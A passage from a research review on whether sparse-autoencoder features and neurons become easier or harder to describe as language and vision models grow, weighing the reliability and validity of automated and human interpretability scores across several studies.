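Delisle and Tan studied a different problem with sparse autoencoders, but they also report description scores for eight models from several families. For each model, they trained several dictionaries on the middle layer from different random starting weights and scored descriptions for one of them. Every dictionary has four features per dimension and 64 active features. These dictionaries are much smaller than those of Heap and colleagues, but as in that study, they grow with model width while the number of active features stays fixed.

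For each model, they scored 100 random features and the 100 features that matter most to the model's predictions. They measured importance by setting a feature to zero and seeing how much worse the predictions became. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the descriptions and Mistral Small 24B scored them, and then the two swapped roles. The scorer read a description and a short excerpt, then judged whether the feature was active at the excerpt's last token. Excerpts where the feature was inactive came from random text or from places where a similar feature was active. The scores below are AUCs with Qwen writing the descriptions.

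| Subject model | Dictionary size | Random features, random counterexamples | Random features, similar counterexamples | Most important features, random counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 3,072 | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.566 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8,192 | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.551 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 16,384 | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.568 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9,216 | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.800 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14,336 | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.761 |

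The scores of random Pythia features rise with model size, as Heap and colleagues found. With Mistral as the explainer, they rise from 0.704 to 0.791. They also rise when the counterexamples activate a similar feature, so the trend doesn't depend entirely on easy counterexamples. But this study has no randomised control, so the result could have the same cause as the rise in random-weight models.

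Scores do not rise with size in the two Gemma 2 models. On random counterexamples, they are equal with Qwen as the explainer and fall slightly, from 0.786 to 0.777, with Mistral. On similar counterexamples, the larger model scores about 0.03 lower with either explainer. That difference is small for samples of 100 features. When Delisle and Tan compared two such samples from one model, their 95 per cent intervals extended about 0.04 to 0.07 on either side. The Gemma scores therefore don't establish a fall, but they don't support a general rise.

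The result may be flat because width grows by only about 56 per cent between these Gemma 2 models, from 2,304 to 3,584, compared with more than fivefold between Pythia 160M and 6.9B. If width causes most of the rise in scores, the Gemma models should differ little.

Scores also vary by model family. Random features score 0.833 in Gemma 2 9B but 0.789 in Qwen 2.5 7B, although the two models have the same width and equally large dictionaries. They score 0.832 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.773 in Pythia 1.4B, although Gemma's dictionary is only an eighth larger. These gaps are about as large as the difference between Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B, so comparing sizes across families could produce a trend in either direction.

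### Features that rebuild one dominant direction

The most important Pythia features score only a little above chance, and Delisle and Tan attribute this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. These values cause most of the variance in the residual stream to lie along one direction, the first principal component. In the middle layer of Pythia 6.9B, this direction accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance.

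A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct this direction from one feature that points along it, or from several that point partly along it and cancel one another in other directions. Training usually produces several such features, which differ from one run to the next. Removing one disrupts the cancellation and makes the model's predictions much worse, so these features rank as highly important. Their activity does not correspond to an ordinary topic or word, which would explain why the descriptions fail.

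To avoid the problem, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and added it back to the result afterwards. The scores of the most important features then rose to 0.737, 0.732 and 0.757 in the three Pythia models, in order of size. Between the smallest and largest models, these scores increased by only 0.020, or 0.029 with Mistral as the explainer, while the scores of random features from the same dictionaries increased by 0.062 with either explainer.

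The rise in scores may therefore be weaker among the features that the model relies on most, though the samples are too small to be sure. This difference would matter because random sampling gives every feature the same weight, so thousands of simple features with little effect on predictions could dominate the average for a large dictionary.

### Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report scores for features in Gemma 2 9B and the larger Gemma 2 27B. Their explainer takes a feature's direction as input instead of the texts that activate the feature most strongly. They trained it first on existing descriptions, then on pairs of its own candidate descriptions, to prefer the one whose matching texts activate the feature more strongly.

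They also evaluated descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so the two subject models can be compared with the same explainer. For one measure, generative accuracy, a language model writes new texts from the description, and the researchers check whether those texts activate the feature. The results are percentages for two layers of each model, called A and B here.

| Explainer | 9B, layer A | 27B, layer A | 9B, layer B | 27B, layer B |
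|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 49.4 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 35.3 | 49.3 | 18.6 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 53.6 | 54.5 | 26.6 |

At layer A, the larger model scores higher with two of the explainers and lower with the third. At layer B, it scores far lower with all three. The same pattern appears in the input score, which measures how accurately a description captures the texts that activate the feature. With Claude's descriptions, the input score rises from 71.3 in the smaller model to 73.3 in the larger one at layer A, and falls from 86.3 to 42.0 at layer B.

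The SAEExplainer results don't isolate the effect of model scale, because the dictionary also grows, from about 16,000 features for the 9B model to about 131,000 for the 27B model. The explainer in the SAEExplainer row changes too, because He and colleagues built it from the chat version of each model they studied. And scores at the two layers of the 27B model differ so much that two other layers might well have reversed the comparison.

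The low scores at layer B are evidence against a simple rule that features in larger dictionaries are easier to describe. The effect of dictionary size may depend on the kind of test. For a feature that responds only to "March", the description "months of the year" can score well on detection with random counterexamples, but it would score badly on generative accuracy because most texts written from it would mention other months. A larger dictionary could therefore raise detection scores and lower generative accuracy in the same model.

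Karne tested whether a feature's label, its published short description, holds when the same sentence appears in another language or alphabet. He used Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters and kept the dictionary size fixed at 16,384 features. The test uses Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, with an exact conversion between the two.

He began with features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it, and kept those whose labels named a topic or meaning. He then counted how often each feature failed to activate on the Serbian versions. This miss rate measures whether the feature is as general as its label implies. It is not an interpretability score, since no scorer predicts anything from the label.

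In layer 16 of the 27B model, the features missed 14.8 per cent of reworded English sentences and 21.0 per cent of Serbian ones. By layer 53, the English rate had fallen to 7.3 per cent, but the Serbian rate had risen to 30.1 per cent. The features in layer 53 also missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as Latin text with the same words.

Karne reports the same ordering of languages and the same growing gap between the alphabets in the 1B and 12B models, so the problem is not limited to large models. Tests on English text would not reveal it. A description could therefore score equally well in two models even if the feature it describes were less general in one of them.

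In a manual check of 60 misses in the 27B model, Karne judged that 92 per cent of the labels at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples. But the concept in the label was present in only 58 per cent of the missed sentences. In the other cases, the feature was active on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label did not cover. Labels based on the strongest examples can therefore leave out part of what a feature responds to, even after a sparse autoencoder has separated mixed concepts.

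### The part that the dictionaries leave out

A dictionary's interpretability score covers only the features in it. Sparse autoencoders don't reconstruct activations exactly, and the score leaves out the reconstruction error. If that error makes up a larger share of the activations in larger subject models, a stable or rising score applies to a shrinking part of what the model represents.

Researchers usually report the remainder as the fraction of variance that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Delisle and Tan show that massive activations make this figure misleading. Let *w* be the share of variance along the dominant direction, and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the unreproduced fractions along that direction and outside it. The total is

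*E* = *wE*₁ + (1 − *w*)*E*₂

The autoencoder reproduces the dominant direction almost perfectly, so *E*₁ is close to zero. For Pythia 6.9B, *w* is 0.955 and *E*₂ is 0.284, so the total error is about 0.045 × 0.284, or 0.013. The dictionary appears to miss only 1.3 per cent of the variance, but it misses 28 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

| Subject model | Variance along the dominant direction | Total variance missed | Variance missed outside that direction |
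|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 22.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

Across the Pythia models, the total share of variance that the features miss does not grow steadily with size, but the share they miss outside the dominant direction more than doubles. Between the two Gemma models, the increase is less than one percentage point. The scores of random features follow a similar pattern, rising across Pythia and staying flat across Gemma. The Pythia 6.9B features score 0.812 and reproduce about 72 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction, while the 160M features score 0.723 and reproduce about 85 per cent.

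The larger remainder may result mostly from the fixed limit of 64 active features. Delisle and Tan also approximated the activations with principal components, choosing the 64 most useful ones at each token. This method left out 21 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction in Pythia 70M and 64 per cent in Pythia 6.9B. The wider model's activations are therefore harder to compress into 64 numbers even without a sparse autoencoder.

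In GPT-2, raising the limit on active features from 64 to 128 reduced the share of variance outside the dominant direction that the dictionary missed from 14.9 to 11.3 per cent. Doubling the number of features in the dictionary instead reduced it to 13.1 per cent. A comparison across model sizes could allow more active features in larger models until every dictionary missed the same share. If scores still rose with model size, incomplete coverage would be a less likely explanation for the rise.

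Variance is also an imperfect measure of what the autoencoder misses, because a small part of the activations can strongly affect the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan replaced the activations with the autoencoder's copy and measured the increase in prediction error. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, rose by about 17 per cent in Pythia 160M, 11 per cent in Pythia 1.4B and 27 per cent in Pythia 6.9B, so the missing part contains information that the models use. The increase was greatest in the largest of the three models, but it did not grow steadily with size.

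High scores for dictionary features therefore provide little information about concepts that have no human counterpart. Such concepts could be in the part of the activations that the dictionary does not reconstruct, along with an unknown number of ordinary concepts excluded by the limit on active features.

Gemma 2 27B is the largest subject model with description scores in these studies. Delisle and Tan also trained dictionaries of 32,768 features for Llama 3.1 70B, but they scored descriptions only for smaller models.

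## Whether the scores are reliable enough to compare models

Comparisons of dictionary features across model sizes often depend on small differences in score. The two Gemma 2 models in Delisle and Tan, for example, differed by only about 0.03 on the harder test. Such differences are meaningful only if the score is reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives roughly the same result, and valid, meaning that a higher score indicates a more accurate description. Some flaws in scoring only add noise, which averages out over enough features. Others bias the scores in favour of large or small models, and scoring more features does not remove that bias.

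### Scoring the same features repeatedly

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues tested reliability by scoring the same features many times while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used about 250 features each from Pythia 160M and the chat version of Apertus 8B, a multilingual Swiss model.

They took texts from the Pile, a mixed collection on which they and others had trained the dictionaries; C4, a collection of web pages; Wikipedia; and code from GitHub. To test the effect of chance, they made five random draws of 10 texts from the 100 that activated each feature most strongly. They also compared two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, and had Gemini Flash reword each description three times without changing its meaning. Gemini Flash was the scorer in every test.

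A purity score was calculated in addition to the simulation, detection and fuzzing scores. The scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and purity is high if the texts that express it clearly also activate the feature most strongly.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the variance between different features divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. If these variances were 0.03 and 0.01, for example, the ICC would be 0.03 / 0.04, or 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues generally treat 0.75 or more as good and less than 0.5 as poor. An ICC near 0 means that two scores of one feature differ about as much as the scores of two different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0.

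Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

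A description's simulation or detection score changes little when the description is reworded, but changes a lot when it is scored on different texts. Some of that change may be legitimate, because a feature that responds to legal language will rarely activate on computer code. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text.

In all five draws, the explainer described one Pythia feature in nearly the same words, as responding to algebraic equations and similar expressions, but the feature's simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. The difference must therefore come mainly from the texts used for scoring.

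The same feature had a detection score of 0.65 in every draw, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it appears. The scorer gave yes-or-no answers on 10 activating and 10 non-activating texts, so the score moves in steps of 0.05 and can easily miss small changes in accuracy. The simulation test may have been unusually noisy. The paper describes it as predicting a value for every token, but the published prompt asks for only one number per text, and a correlation based on so few numbers can vary widely by chance.

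Fuzzing scores have a low ICC for every change, including rewording. On Pythia, their averages ranged only from 0.53 to 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5. When nearly all features score about the same, even modest noise produces a low ICC. Heap and colleagues also relied mainly on fuzzing, but their averages over 100 features are more reliable than the scores of single features.

### Differences between dictionary designs

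Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three sparse autoencoder designs to see whether a real difference between dictionaries would stand out from the variation caused by the procedure. For every score and both models, the four procedural choices together accounted for more variance than the design. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 50 per cent, the source of texts for 38 per cent and the design for 2 per cent. The design's largest share was 15 per cent, for detection on Apertus. These figures come from the paper's full table, and some figures in its main text differ.

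The result depends partly on which options the researchers chose. Replacing web pages with computer code is a drastic change, and a study restricted to similar collections of English text would probably have attributed less variance to the source of the text. The comparison also includes four procedural choices but only one property of the dictionary.

The variance shares are a poor guide to how much average scores differ. On Pythia, average simulation scores for the three designs ranged from 0.602 to 0.756, a gap of 0.154, which is slightly larger than the gap between the four text sources. Yet the source of texts had a much larger share of the variance because it changed the scores of individual features, often in opposite directions, and these changes partly cancel out in an average.

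### Noise that averages out and shifts that do not

A comparison of model sizes depends on averages, so a low ICC does not rule it out. If the scores of 250 features vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 and their errors are independent, the standard error of the average is

0.3 / √250 ≈ 0.02

An error that affects all features in the same direction does not shrink in this way. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.705 with texts from the Pile, 0.674 with C4, 0.663 with Wikipedia and 0.567 with code. If one research group scored a small model on the Pile, another scored a larger model on code, and the larger model's average was 0.10 lower, we could not infer anything about the effect of model size, because switching from the Pile to code alone lowered the Pythia average by 0.138.

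The risk is smaller when both groups use ordinary prose, since the averages for the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia differ by at most 0.042. The direction of the shift also depends on the type of score. Code gave the lowest average for simulation but the highest for detection, where the four averages ranged from 0.655 to 0.688.

Averages were steadier than the scores of single features when the researchers changed the text source, explainer or wording. Random draws were an exception for simulation and purity. These are the average simulation scores for each draw:

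| Draw | Pythia 160M | Apertus 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | −0.004 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.004 |

The averages differ by up to 0.65, and they rise and fall together in two unrelated models. If each feature had its own independent draw, averages over this many features should differ by only a few hundredths. Each draw may have taken the same positions in the ranked list of 100 texts for every feature, although the paper does not say so. In that case, the scores are noisier here than they would be in a study that samples texts separately for each feature.

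In the table, the two models differ by less than 0.07 within any one draw, whereas comparing draw 2 on Pythia with draw 4 on Apertus would give a difference of 0.65. Researchers comparing model sizes should therefore choose texts in exactly the same way for every model and check whether the difference between the averages persists across several draws. Van der Ben and colleagues also recommend repeated draws, but their proposed check uses the ICC and the overlap between the highest-scoring features, which matter more to someone choosing individual features to study.

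The study does not test the effect of model size. Apertus has about 50 times as many parameters as Pythia 160M, but it also has different training data and a dictionary four times as large. On texts from the Pile, Apertus scores lower than Pythia on simulation (0.532 against 0.705) but higher on detection (0.694 against 0.655), so which model scores higher depends on the scoring method.

Using the same texts for both models doesn't remove every bias. To find about 250 sufficiently active features in each model, the researchers sampled 300 from Pythia but 2,000 from Apertus. The average scores therefore cover most of the features sampled from Pythia but only about an eighth of those from Apertus. If rarely active features are harder to describe, this selection would favour Apertus, which has the larger dictionary.

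### High scores for inaccurate descriptions

Even a perfectly repeatable score can be high for a bad description. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers recorded whether the neuron activated on each sentence. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description. In a manual check, more than 95 per cent of the test sentences were valid.

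Precision was 0.64, so about a third of the phrases that fitted a description did not activate the neuron. Recall was 0.50, meaning the descriptions covered only half of the passages that activated the neuron. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

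The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero. OpenAI's method describes the strongest activations, so some of the recall errors may come from weak activations that the descriptions weren't meant to cover. The descriptions do capture some information about their neurons. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons.

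Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between the F1 score and the simulation score was −0.1. By this test, a description with a simulation score of 0.95 was no more accurate than one with a score of 0.8. The sample contained no low-scoring descriptions, so this result doesn't show whether a score of 0.8 is better than 0.2.

Huang and colleagues calculate how easily the simulation score misses an over-broad description like "the word *stop*". Suppose that a neuron activates only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's scoring used five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. If a fraction *p* of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the random excerpts does is

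1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the error has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of affecting the score. The description could score 1 even though half of what it covers does not activate the neuron.

The errors that top-and-random scoring misses would bias a comparison between model sizes only if they became more or less common with scale. If neurons in larger models respond to narrower conditions, their descriptions will be too broad more often, and the score will miss most of those errors. If larger models mix more concepts in each neuron, the score will also miss many of the additional meanings. In both cases, the score would overstate the accuracy of the larger model's descriptions. This would hide part of a decline in accuracy, so it could not explain the fall in scores that OpenAI reported.

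Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their descriptions suggest. For a neuron described as representing years, for example, they might give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. They found little or no effect of this kind in the neurons they tested.

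That result would matter if someone used the scores to judge how much of each model's reasoning people understand, since a model could have many well-described neurons that contribute little to its answers. It would not change a comparison of how accurately descriptions predict activations. The audit covered only GPT-2 XL, so it provides no evidence on whether the problem grows with model size.

### Features that miss similar texts

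Dictionary features can have a related problem, in which a feature's activating texts all fit a clear concept but many other texts about the concept do not activate it. To measure how often this happens, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 texts that activate a feature and had it write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The method uses no description of the feature, so an inaccurate description cannot cause low sensitivity.

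In a dictionary of about one million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 activated on no more than a fifth. Human raters could not distinguish most of the new texts that failed to activate a feature from real texts that did activate it. The 82 features make up only about 6 per cent of the high-scoring ones, so these failures would probably have a small effect on the dictionary's average score.

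Sensitivity could still bias a comparison across sizes, because it falls as the dictionary grows. In Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those of about one million. Sensitivity also declined with several other dictionary designs and in Pythia 160M.

One possible reason is that a larger dictionary has more narrow features that activate in place of general ones. If a dictionary has features for both mathematics and algebra, the mathematics feature may stay inactive on algebra because training favours using fewer features. The description "mathematics" is then too broad, but testing it on random non-activating texts seldom reveals this.

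Heap and colleagues gave Pythia 6.9B a dictionary eight times as large as that of Pythia 70M. If each doubling lowered sensitivity by as much as it did in Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity would be about 0.05 lower in the larger Pythia model. The interpretability score would miss much of this decline, so the comparison would favour the larger model. This estimate is rough because Tian and colleagues did not study the effect of subject model size. Giving every model the same dictionary size would remove this bias.

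The decline in sensitivity may be steeper than reported. The analysis excluded features that were rarely active or that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 51 per cent of the features from dictionaries of 65,000 but 79 per cent from those of one million, so the features that remained in the largest dictionaries were more heavily filtered.

### Whether higher scores predict better steering

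Researchers can also use dictionary features to steer a model, which means changing its activations to influence what it writes. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dictionaries with higher interpretability scores are better for steering. The researchers trained 30 dictionaries each for Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. The dictionaries all had about 16,000 features, but they differed in design and in the number of features active at each token.

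The researchers steer a model towards cake, for example, by adding the direction of a cake feature to its activations while it answers an unrelated instruction. A language model then gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so one low rating lowers the score sharply.

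Wang and colleagues compared the two scores with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of dictionary pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. The coefficient was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the dictionary with the higher interpretability score was therefore also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

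The link between interpretability and steering performance may be weak partly because steering rarely worked well. Before the researchers selected the features that steered best, the average steering score in each of the three models was between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. After selection, they found a coefficient of −0.069 between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selecting features. This does not show that interpretability and steering performance are unrelated among the most effective features.

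The weak link between interpretability and usefulness for steering mainly adds noise to comparisons of model sizes, so a small difference in interpretability is little evidence of which model's features are more useful for steering. The coefficient was 0.218 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.458 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.306 for Gemma 2 9B, with no consistent trend by size, although three models could hardly establish one.

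The number of active features could introduce a bias, however. The coefficient was 0.543 among dictionaries with about 50 active features per token but −0.219 among those with about 520. Each figure comes from only 15 dictionaries, and the negative one is well within the range expected by chance. If the pattern is real, allowing more active features in larger models to reproduce their activations equally well would make the interpretability score a poorer guide to steering in those models.

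## Human judgements and tests without an explainer

OpenAI's scores fell with model size when GPT-4 had to find and describe each neuron's pattern. A person looking at the same texts might see a pattern that GPT-4 missed. If units in larger models are also harder for people to interpret, or score lower on a test that uses no written description, a weak explainer can't be the whole cause of the fall. If people find units equally easy to interpret at every model size, the explainer and the scorer become more likely causes.

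Tests without descriptions also allow for patterns that people recognise but can't name. Someone may see at once which of five texts doesn't belong but struggle to say what the other four share. A score based on descriptions would count the unit that activates on those four as a failure.

### Matching images to units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a large human experiment on model size using nine image models, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). They had reason to expect larger models to be easier to understand, because a model with more units needs less superposition, and earlier work had found that models trained on more images make decisions more like people's.

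Most of the nine networks are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across an image. A unit in such a network is the output of one filter, averaged over all positions. In each trial, a participant saw the nine photographs that activate a unit most strongly and the nine that activate it least. Two more photographs, one from each extreme, appeared between the sets. The participant chose the one that matched the strongly activating set, without having to say what the unit responds to. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

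More than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. Only 76,000 of these passed the quality checks, which excluded people who answered too quickly, failed obvious trials or took part more than once. About 30 participants who passed the checks judged each unit.

People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and the researchers found no effect of model size. They also found no clear effect of training set size when they compared pairs of models of the same design, one trained on about 1 million photographs from ImageNet and the other on 400 million images. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the most recent designs scored somewhat lower.

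These results rule out only a large effect. Zimmermann and colleagues chose enough units to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two models, the smallest difference they considered practically relevant. The largest model also has only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the models differ in design as well as size.

The task was deliberately easy, since both photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activation range. For two models, the researchers repeated the task with less extreme photographs and the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the new photographs came from the 99th percentile of activations. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not necessarily easy to understand in the harder one.

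One reason may be that participants can succeed with the wrong idea of what a unit responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the photographs that most strongly activate a unit sensitive to feathers would probably show birds. A participant who thinks the unit responds to birds would choose correctly until a photograph showed feathers without a bird. An over-broad description of a language model's neuron can score well for the same reason, and removing the written description does not fix this problem.

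### An automated test on 835 models

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) extended the comparison by replacing the participants with a measure of how similar two images look. The measure comes from neural networks that other researchers had adjusted to match human judgements of similarity.

Let *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating photographs in the middle, and *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ the two reference sets. The function *s* gives the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

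*p* = σ(α[(*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)) − (*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻))])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The researchers set the constant α using 5 per cent of the units that people had rated. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 trials. It is high when the strongly activating photographs resemble one another and differ from the weakly activating ones.

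Across the models in the human experiment, the average automated and human scores correlated at 0.98. For individual units, the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human scores allows. The researchers also used the automated score to choose the easiest and hardest units in two models before anyone had rated them. A further 236 participants found the first group much easier than the second.

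The automated test covered more than 70 million units in 835 models. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. The human experiment was designed to detect a difference almost as large as this whole range, so it could have missed a real trend.

More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5 between a model's average score and its ImageNet accuracy. This does not directly measure the effect of size, because accurate models are often large but may also have better training data or a newer design. Zimmermann and colleagues did not report a trend with the number of parameters.

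In a separate experiment with model size fixed, the researchers trained one network, ResNet-50, for 100 passes through ImageNet and scored its units after each pass. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If something similar happens in language models, scores could fall with size because larger models predict text better. A fair comparison would then need small and large models that predict equally well.

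ResNet-50 scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. A unit can be easy to recognise without reflecting anything the model has learned, as with the random-weight language models that Heap and colleagues studied.

Most of the difference between image models came from their worst units. The upper end of the range was about 0.95 in every model, but the models with the widest spread had a separate group of units only slightly above chance. Llama neurons in some layers split into two groups in a similar way.

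Layers that were wide relative to the rest of their model tended to have higher scores, although width can vary with depth. Extra units may reduce the need for superposition, which would explain the higher scores. Scores started high in the earliest layers, dipped within the first fifth, rose through most of the model and dropped again in the last tenth. Most of this pattern does not fit OpenAI's suggestion that later layers are harder to explain.

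### Applying the image results to language models

The experiments on images show that a model can improve while its units become harder to recognise, even in a test without an explainer. They are weaker evidence about how large that effect would be in language models, because all 835 models had at least some training on ImageNet, whose categories people chose and named. A language model learns to predict the next token, which may require distinctions that nobody has named.

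Image and language models may also differ in how much their units mix concepts. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, describes polysemantic neurons as an especially severe problem in standard language models. If so, a trend among image units with mostly single meanings may be weak evidence about neurons that combine several. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders on an image model and found no systematic improvement over its original units, though they call this analysis exploratory.

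People can compare photographs at a glance, but they have to read text and may need several sentences of context. A language model neuron that depends on a much earlier word could look meaningless in a short excerpt. Human tests are harder in this respect on text than on images, and the difficulty might grow if larger models make more use of long context.

### People rating neurons in language models

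Elhage and colleagues asked people to judge neurons directly in language models of five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. They did this to test a change to the model's design.

The researchers replaced the model's usual activation function with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. SoLU leaves the list (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). It therefore weakens a concept spread over many neurons much more than one that occupies a single neuron, which should make the model more likely to give concepts their own neurons.

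The raters, who were among the paper's authors, spent one to two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages that strongly activated it, with the active tokens highlighted. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. They did not know which model a neuron came from. At each size, they rated 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model.

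| Subject models | Ordinary neurons marked interpretable | SoLU neurons marked interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

In the ordinary models, the share hardly changed with size, which is some evidence against a steep decline in what people can recognise over a range that extends far beyond GPT-2 XL. But the samples are small. If the share in the four smaller models was 35 per cent overall, the difference between them and the largest model has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a true fall of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

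The result is also compatible with falling simulation scores. If two thirds of the neurons already had no clear pattern and became even harder to describe as the model grew, OpenAI's average would fall, but the share Anthropic's raters marked as interpretable would stay the same.

The share of neurons judged interpretable falls more clearly in the SoLU models, from about 60 to 42 per cent, which is a larger drop than sampling error would usually produce. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can understand but not within two minutes. They had the impression that this was true of the 64-layer model. Alternatively, SoLU may work less well in very large or deep models. This second explanation would more easily account for the stable share in the ordinary models, but the few interpretable neurons in those models may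 be the simplest ones, whose meaning stays obvious at any model size.

Some neurons seemed to become more specific with scale. For example, a small model's neuron for hexadecimal numbers appeared to split into several neurons in a larger model, each for a particular character such as "3". Such splitting could offset a growing number of neurons that are hard to interpret, leaving the overall share of interpretable neurons unchanged.

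The researchers also noticed neurons in late layers that are easier to understand from what the model writes next. One activates on the token "n" and makes "app" more likely, which helps the model spell "nappies". An explainer that considers only what activates this neuron could miss its role, even though the concept is ordinary.

One of the three raters marked about 20 per cent of the ordinary neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40 per cent, apparently because the stricter rater was less willing to ignore weak activations. If a strict rater judged one model size and a lenient rater judged another, the comparison could show a false trend of about 20 percentage points.

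Elhage and colleagues had hoped their measure would be informative because a neuron with a single meaning at strong activations would usually have a single meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to have clear strong activations. In the SoLU models, they found signs that other concepts remained in the weaker activations, where a step added after SoLU could amplify them again. The ratings therefore describe neurons at their strongest activations in models of every size.

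### Finding the text that does not belong

Paulo and Belrose (2025) introduced a similar text-based test for dictionary features in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. In this test, called intruder detection, a person or language model sees five short texts, four of which activate the same feature, and has to pick out the one that does not. The intruder activates some other feature, and some of its tokens are highlighted so that it looks like the rest. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

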